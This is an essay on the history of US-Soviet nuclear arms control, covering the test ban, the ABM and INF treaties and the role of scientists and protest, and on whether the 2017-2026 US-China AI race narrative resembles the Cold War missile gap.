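In 1963, seventeen years after the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first treaty in which they restrained their nuclear programmes. It was a partial ban on nuclear tests, which are much harder to hide than germ laboratories. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences, and in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. They did this without much trust. President Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" even at the 1987 signing.

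### The test ban

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fallout from the American Bravo test of 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one crew member's death. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout that gets into food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a tentative estimate that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

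In May 1954, Eisenhower told the National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Burr and Montford describe him as interested in stopping nuclear tests but unwilling to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, finds that Eisenhower was not naturally drawn to a test ban and preferred other proposals, but that protest at home and abroad made the government put a test ban first.

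The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping its own nuclear tests. Before Eisenhower responded, the three governments sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded in a joint report that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after the report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. Talks on a permanent ban began in October.

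Underground tests were the difficulty, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. They had some reason to think so, since Eisenhower hoped inspection would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev was also bluffing about his missiles in those years, and he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

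Meanwhile, American opponents of a ban kept finding new ways the Soviets might cheat. They claimed that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge cavern. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls this claim exaggerated. New data also seemed to show that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes, but this turned out to be wrong.

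By the early 1960s the two sides were arguing over the number of inspections. The Americans had asked for 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies they expected about 100 such tremors a year. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five inspections, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

Suppose that ten of those 100 tremors were illegal tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one test, six would have about an even chance, and 20 would have about a nine-in-ten chance. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites and do better. So the difference between three and six mattered, but a government that cheated would have run a serious risk either way.

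Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought an imperfect test ban was less dangerous than no ban. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. But conservative Republicans in the Senate, which had to approve any treaty, insisted on a system that nobody could evade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to keep its superiority. That objection would have applied even if the Soviets had never cheated, so more inspectors could not have satisfied it.

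The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and it and the United States tested more than 200 weapons in the next sixteen months. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more anxious for an agreement. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a few inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The talks stalled again over the number of inspections. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

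On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. American negotiators had proposed such a ban several times since 1959. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own instruments, so they did not have to agree on inspections. The negotiators finished the treaty in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

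Fallout then dropped towards natural levels, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, although France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The Joint Chiefs supported it only on conditions that included continued testing, and the superpowers made underground tests routine. With less fallout, the public also lost its most immediate reason to object to testing.

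### Why a defence can provoke more missiles

In 1960 and 1961 a group of American academics described what agreements between enemies could achieve. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that rivals shared an interest in avoiding a war neither wanted. They cared less about the number of weapons than about whether a weapon gave either side a reason to strike first. According to *Are you really in a race?*, specialists came to call their book and three other publications from those years the "bibles" of arms control. All four had links to a joint seminar at Harvard and MIT.

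Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, credits these academics with the idea behind the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors that destroy incoming warheads. He says most military officers found their theory odd. It seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles, and should not defend its own cities even if it one day could.

A missile defence could make the country that built it less safe. Suppose the Soviet Union has 200 warheads that would survive an American attack, and its leaders believe that all 200 must be able to reach the United States to deter one. The United States builds 200 interceptors. Cautious Soviet planners assume that every interceptor will work, so they add 200 more warheads. If only half of the interceptors work, 300 warheads will get through, 100 more than if the United States had built no defence. The Soviet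 Union can keep responding this way as long as an extra warhead costs less than the interceptor needed to stop it.

Missile defences can also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and can intercept 200, and that a surprise attack would destroy all but 150 of the victim's warheads. Without interceptors, the attacker would still be hit by those 150, so neither side would want to attack. With interceptors, the attacker might stop all 150, while a country that waited could be hit by as many as 800. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, and would know that the other had one too.

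A cheap and almost perfect defence would avoid the first problem, because a rival could not overcome it by adding warheads, but nobody knew how to build one. The defences that engineers could offer were good enough to worry a rival but too unreliable to depend on.

### From the seminar to the ABM Treaty

Several members of the Harvard-MIT seminar soon had government jobs. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner, who both worked for Kennedy, and Henry Kissinger, who later worked for Nixon. Wiesner also attended President Johnson's meeting with his advisers about an ABM system on 4 January 1967, along with Herbert York and three other past or present presidential science advisers (White House, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, 1967). York later wrote that the scientists all advised against trying to defend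 the country from a Soviet attack.

In June 1967, Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. "What an insane road we are both following," McNamara said that month, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021). Over lunch, McNamara explained to Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising, but Kosygin was not persuaded. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* reports that Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, because he thought this was a commercial approach to the problem. Johnson told Kosygin that he had held back the American system to allow time for talks, but Kosygin refused to discuss defences alone, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

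American scientists had been making McNamara's argument to Soviet ones for years. Many of them met at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides since 1957. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos when the German threat ended, was the secretary-general. At a conference in India in January 1964, two Americans presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* finds that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after informal meetings with Americans. From 1965 the biochemist Paul Doty, another member of the seminar, led a smaller group of Americans and Soviets that continued the discussion.

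Evangelista made the main case for Pugwash's influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), concluding that such networks were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet policies because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Rani tested this argument claim by claim and found strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but much weaker evidence that the scientists changed their government's. Soviet leaders may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they lost little by giving it up, whatever their scientists said. If they still had hopes for it, the scientists' warnings were probably decisive. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely.

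Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro shows that the argument had not convinced one of the most powerful men in Moscow by mid-1967, three years after it began to persuade Soviet scientists. He may have learned it as much from McNamara as from the scientists. Adler lists other Soviet motives for an agreement, including fear of American technology, a wish for official equality with the United States, and the hope of saving money. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov claimed in 1972 that Pugwash proposals had led to six treaties, including the ABM Treaty, but he was reporting to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on a movement he had helped to lead.

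In the United States the scientists also argued in public. Herman Kahn complained that about 90 per cent of those who normally spoke out on defence opposed anti-ballistic missiles. Nixon went ahead with a system in 1969 but changed its main purpose from protecting the population to protecting missile silos.

The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around an ICBM field, and an amendment in 1974 reduced this to one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it served several purposes at once. Some supporters wanted disarmament, some wanted stability, and some wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union, and they did not have to agree on which goal mattered most.

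Satellites could monitor the treaty because a national missile defence needs radars large enough to see from space. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The United States noticed and complained. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began to tear the radar down.

A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. It kept deploying them after the treaty limited those defences, and the Soviet Union followed. This brought back the danger the theorists had wanted to remove. An attacker with single-warhead missiles needs at least one missile for every silo, but 100 missiles carrying ten warheads each could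 threaten 1,000 silos.

Rani doubts that the ABM Treaty did much to slow the build-up, because the Soviet stockpile kept growing rapidly and neither country had been about to build a full national defence. The treaty did more for diplomacy, by giving both governments a shared way to discuss stability and making later negotiations easier.

### Protest and fear in the early 1980s

Relations were bad again by 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and deployed a new medium-range missile, the SS-20, which could hit any capital in western Europe. NATO planned to answer the SS-20 with American missiles in western Europe. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and wanted to put off arms talks until he had modernised American nuclear forces.

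The Freeze campaign grew out of a proposal by Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in Central Park in New York to support it. Knopf, who took part in the movement before he studied it, concludes that the campaign never achieved a freeze but made Reagan open talks sooner than he had intended. He also finds that once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the terms.

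In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based missile defence that critics called Star Wars. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Later the same month a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in eastern Europe on alert.

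How close this came to war is still in dispute. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack. A secret review for the White House in 1990 took the alert far more seriously and said the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

On 20 November some 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but also that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent. Three days after the broadcast, the first of the new American missiles reached West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range weapons.

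Reagan's view of Soviet leaders was changing, however. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. Acheson and Connally had not allowed for such fear in 1949. Reagan made a conciliatory speech in January 1984, fourteen months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The war scare, the film and the protests may all have contributed to the change, but his diary does not show how much each did.

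### Gorbachev and the scientists

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and continued the moratorium through 1986, although Reagan would not join it. His adviser Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, wanted to show that outsiders could verify it. In May 1986 Velikhov agreed with Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations around both countries' test sites. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. Gorbachev was letting a private American group monitor his main test site from nearby, whereas Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year.

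The House of Representatives voted that August to stop all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate took six more years to agree to a halt. Von Hippel and colleagues, including Cochran, believe the openness had a dramatic effect on the House. The timing supports them, though they are describing their own work.

Soviet scientists also advised on how to respond to Star Wars. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, led studies that recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told a Moscow audience that if both sides cut their missiles, Americans would lose interest in defending against them. Gorbachev at first insisted that Reagan restrict Star Wars before any deal, and their summit at Reykjavik in October 1986 failed over this condition. In February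 1987 he dropped it for a deal on medium-range missiles.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads, because officials thought checking that would be too intrusive. It also did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft.

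### The dispute over causes

The American missile build-up under Reagan gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain, but did not ensure that it would. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused when only it had any to give up. It accepted after the United States had deployed missiles it could trade away. But the same deployment had led Gorbachev's predecessors to leave the talks, and Star Wars held up an agreement in 1986. The INF Treaty is therefore good evidence for part of the view that Reagan deserves sole credit for ending the Cold War. Many observers hold that view, which the publisher's page for Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* disputes.

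The case for crediting Gorbachev rests on what changed between 1983 and 1987. American missiles were arriving and the Soviet economy was weak before he took office, but he stopped nuclear testing, let in foreign scientists and accepted much larger cuts than the United States did. He still needed an American president willing to agree, and by 1984 Reagan was looking for a way to talk.

The evidence that protest mattered is strongest for the start of each process. Protest made testing an urgent issue in the 1950s and brought Reagan into negotiations early in the 1980s, but it did not settle the number of inspections in 1963 or win a freeze. The insiders who argued in security terms contributed more to the details, by showing how to detect a test or why a defence could backfire. They also depended on leaders who were willing to listen. Gorbachev listened to Velikhov, while York and Wiesner had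 failed to get a full test ban from two presidents who were sympathetic to one.

Equality between the superpowers also helped. Evangelista lists it among the conditions for cooperation, along with the cost of the arms race and memories of the Second World War. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any agreement would have required one side to give up much more than the other. By 1972 each could retaliate after an attack. Falling slightly behind was no longer a disaster, so restraint was less risky.

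### What remains in 2026

The partial test ban is still in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of violating it, the INF Treaty in 2019. Eoin McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023. New START expired in February 2026.

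A treaty banning all nuclear tests has existed since 1996 but has never taken effect, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. Von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear power except North Korea has nonetheless observed it since 1998. The Trump administration has accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but it has given no evidence about Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence about China. It has also revived the idea of putting missile interceptors in orbit. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell steeply after the Cold War but has probably grown by a few hundred in the past three years because China is expanding its arsenal.

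## The idea of an AI race between the United States and China, 2017-2026

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030. Eight years later, the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

The term "AI race" can refer to several contests. Hardly anyone disputes that Chinese and American companies compete for customers, or that both countries' armed forces want AI. A more specific claim shaped policy under President Biden. It holds that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first, and that whichever country does so will permanently dominate the other. Like the claim of a missile gap, it concerns what a rival is building and why, so evidence can count for or against it.

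### From the Chinese plan to the chip controls

Some of the earliest warnings about Chinese AI claimed far more than China had published. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

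In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors. That same year, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even if no race existed.

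The idea became official through the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In 2021 the Commission warned that the United States was not prepared enough to compete with China. It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

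In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Earlier controls had targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. The 2022 controls targeted the computing power needed to train large models, and the department tightened them in 2023 and 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

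The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the reasoning behind the controls changed. In 2021 and 2022, officials and researchers, some from the AI safety field, went from worrying that anyone might misuse advanced AI to worrying about China in particular. They feared China might reach AGI first and gain advantages they did not specify. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more of Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI was close and would give its first owner lasting dominance. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that these officials had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

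### DeepSeek and the two ways to win

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models and seemed to have needed far less computing power. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling DeepSeek's release AI's "Sputnik moment".

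Sputnik was a real achievement but a poor guide to how many missiles the Soviet Union had. DeepSeek's R1 model was also a real achievement, and people interpreted it according to what they already believed. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed R1. DeepSeek had trained it on a chip that Nvidia had weakened so that US export controls would allow its sale in China. American officials concluded that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while the state news agency Xinhua concluded that they had failed and had forced Chinese companies to innovate. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

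Trump's officials kept the idea of a race but changed what winning meant. Several doubted AGI was near. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The Action Plan of July 2025 was accordingly meant to spread American chips, models and standards abroad, speed up data centre construction and remove regulation at home.

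Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed. He said at an Axios event in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025)). That December Trump agreed to license sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said, "This decision is nuts." Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, which quotes him, defended the sales on the grounds that AI progress had levelled off, a claim that events in 2026 have disproved.

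Everyone in this dispute wanted to beat China, but calling the contest a race did not settle how soon AGI would come or how quickly China could replace Nvidia's chips. They disagreed on both questions and therefore recommended opposite policies.

### Who promoted the race

In a 2026 study, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced the race narrative through advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and lobbying campaigns to learn where it came from and what its promoters wanted. The Transformer article, by one of the four, draws on that study and compares the narrative with Chinese plans and the views of specialists on China.

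Companies used the race narrative for very different purposes. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more, and both won large contracts. The day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's head, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Nvidia used the rivalry to argue for selling chips to China, while Anthropic used it to argue against such sales.

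The article also describes ties between companies and government. Sacks had invested in several AI companies, and two of Trump's other senior technology officials had come from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI. Under Biden, policy drew on research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The article discloses that this foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

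As with the US Air Force and the missile gap, this evidence shows who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but it cannot prove that they were insincere. According to the article, some promoters of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a more careful comparison with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats.

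There is some evidence that the argument persuades policymakers. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favoured regulating AI changed their position when he brought up China, according to Responsible Statecraft, but he had an interest in believing this. At a June 2026 discussion recorded in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, one speaker said the race did not drive most American policy but got too much attention because it was simple.

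### The argument against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents also argued that it would harm innovation. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for. The campaign therefore shows how companies used competition with China to argue against regulation, but it is weaker evidence that this argument decided the outcome.

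On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order would set up "a voluntary framework" for companies to share new models with the government before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Officials feared that powerful models, such as Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos, could help attackers break into computer systems.

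The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to Lawfare, Sacks, who had left his post, telephoned Trump that morning, and one official said that he had "derailed it". Trump explained, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody, and I don't want to do anything" to get in the way of that lead. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks believes regulation would make the United States fall behind in a potentially existential race and hurt American companies.

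The order was itself a national security measure, and it would not have compelled anyone. In January 2025 Sacks had argued that Trump was right to revoke Biden's safety rules because R1 showed the race was very competitive. By May 2026 Trump was arguing that the United States should not risk a new review because it was ahead. If being level with China and being ahead of it both count against oversight, the case against oversight does not really depend on China's progress. Someone could consistently want maximum speed in both situations, but would need a reason that holds whatever China does.

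Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this trade of safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". The title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Abiri, a law professor in China, accepts that national security matters, but says dropping the rules would serve it only if the speed gained led to a lasting advantage, regulation slowed companies considerably, and getting ahead without safeguards made the country safer overall.

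He denies all three. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so he thinks a few months of extra speed cannot produce a lasting lead. Drawing partly on experience with environmental regulation, he argues that clear rules can help companies. He also argues that unregulated models would give attackers better tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and that a race to AGI would push companies to deploy systems they could not control.

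Abiri's argument is strongest on safety, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it regardless of which country is ahead. His evidence about costs is less convincing, since environmental rules may be a poor guide to AI, and some safety tests surely take time. A supporter of the race could also say that a narrow gap makes every month more valuable, but that is a stronger objection to a long compulsory delay than to an order like the one Trump postponed.

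### Is it another missile gap?

China's published plans do not support the strongest claim in the race narrative, which is that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. According to the Transformer article, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", so it need not mean a machine that matches people at everything.

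Published plans can hide a secret programme, as when the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and kept developing them. But training the largest models takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide, and the Transformer article finds no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power for such a programme.

Chinese laboratories also have fewer advanced chips than American ones, partly because of American export controls. The shortage is therefore better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. China's decision not to pool the chips it has is stronger evidence of its aims.

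China's leading AI companies have more ambitious goals than those in the country's national plans. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports that Alibaba presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at a conference in Hangzhou in September 2025. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

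Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at Brookings, told a House committee that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that China's policymakers and industry as a whole are running several other races, such as making models more efficient. Chinese AI companies also have smaller budgets. Zhipu raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

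These companies' aims matter because the American effort is also mostly private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. If companies' ambitions are enough to say that America is racing, they should be enough to say the same of China. Judging by its plans and spending, the Chinese government does not fit the race narrative, but some Chinese companies increasingly do.

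The comparison with the missile gap also fails because China's AI capability is real. Most of the Soviet ICBMs that Americans feared did not exist, but anyone can test a Chinese AI model, and the best are good. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates China level in AI models with a group of rich democracies (the G7 and others). It puts China ahead in energy, raw materials and connected devices such as phones and cars, and the democracies ahead in chips, cloud computing and software services. This looks like ordinary industrial competition, in which each side leads in some things and can sell to the other.

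Military competition differs from a race to superintelligence because armies can benefit from less advanced AI. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has said that military AI will be a race and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could bring major changes to warfare, and accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony". Each government has reason to watch the other's weapons, but Chinese military drones are not evidence that China has a superintelligence project.

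Another difficulty, raised by Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, is that a race needs a finish line. The space race had one on the Moon, but they think AI competition has none because rivals soon learn what the leader knows. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. The American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 helped Soviet physicists in the same way.

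Arbel and Tokson admit exceptions. Western companies have kept their lead in the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades because the necessary factories and experience are hard to copy. A system that could improve itself might also turn a short lead into a long one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Nobody knows if they are right, and anyone who thinks they are wrong could see great value in a lead of a few months.

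### The hawks' best case

The best case for treating China as a dangerous competitor is that Chinese companies have the skills to build very advanced AI and answer to a government that can direct them and could change its policy quickly. This case holds even if China has no secret plan for superintelligence. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company, rather than an American one, had announced a powerful new AI system in late 2022. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives the starkest version of the fear, that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage.

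Hawks also point to how Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, can cheaply copy some of the other model's abilities. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that in 2026 American prosecutors charged three people accused of ordering about 750 servers with restricted chips, worth nearly $170 million, and routing them through Thailand. Such cases suggest that some of China's progress depends on American technology, and that better enforcement could slow it.

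At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of the controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. Both effects are possible, since a company short of chips has good reason to design models that need fewer. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* suggests that the controls may also have made open models, which users can run and adapt themselves, more valuable.

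A more immediate fear concerns ordinary trade. Axios describes China flooding foreign markets with cheap products that gather data and could help it monitor American companies and citizens. The United States can guard against this without dropping safety rules for its own companies.

It is harder to judge how bad coming second would be. In the game of racing and holding back, lowering the payoff for being left behind from 0 to −8 made racing the better choice once the chance of a racing rival passed one in ten. Many hawks reason this way about superintelligence, and the lack of a Chinese programme does not refute them, because the chance that China will race could still exceed one in ten.

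But the calculation assumes that racing is safe. Suppose that a race by either side risks losing control of the AI, and that this risk lowers each side's payoff by 3 points. Holding back is then worth 4 − 15*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival races, and racing is worth −2*p*. Racing is now better only if *p* is above about 0.31. The more dangerous the technology is to its own makers, the stronger the evidence that China will race has to be before racing makes sense. People who agree on how likely China is to race can therefore still disagree about whether the United States should race, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

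### How the claim sounds in China

Chinese leaders also talk about AI as a national contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Abiri sees a version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Chinese policy, although he warns that outsiders have to infer the government's reasons from public statements. When China issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a draft requirement that every service get a licence in advance, but kept security assessments and strict political controls on content.

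Chinese state media present the American race narrative as both a threat and a compliment. Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. The state-run Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks disappear. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University told a Chinese news site that three American administrations had all regarded China as their most important strategic competitor in AI.

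The narrative also affects people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it illustrates the security dilemma, in which Americans who call for speed strengthen the Chinese officials who want the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

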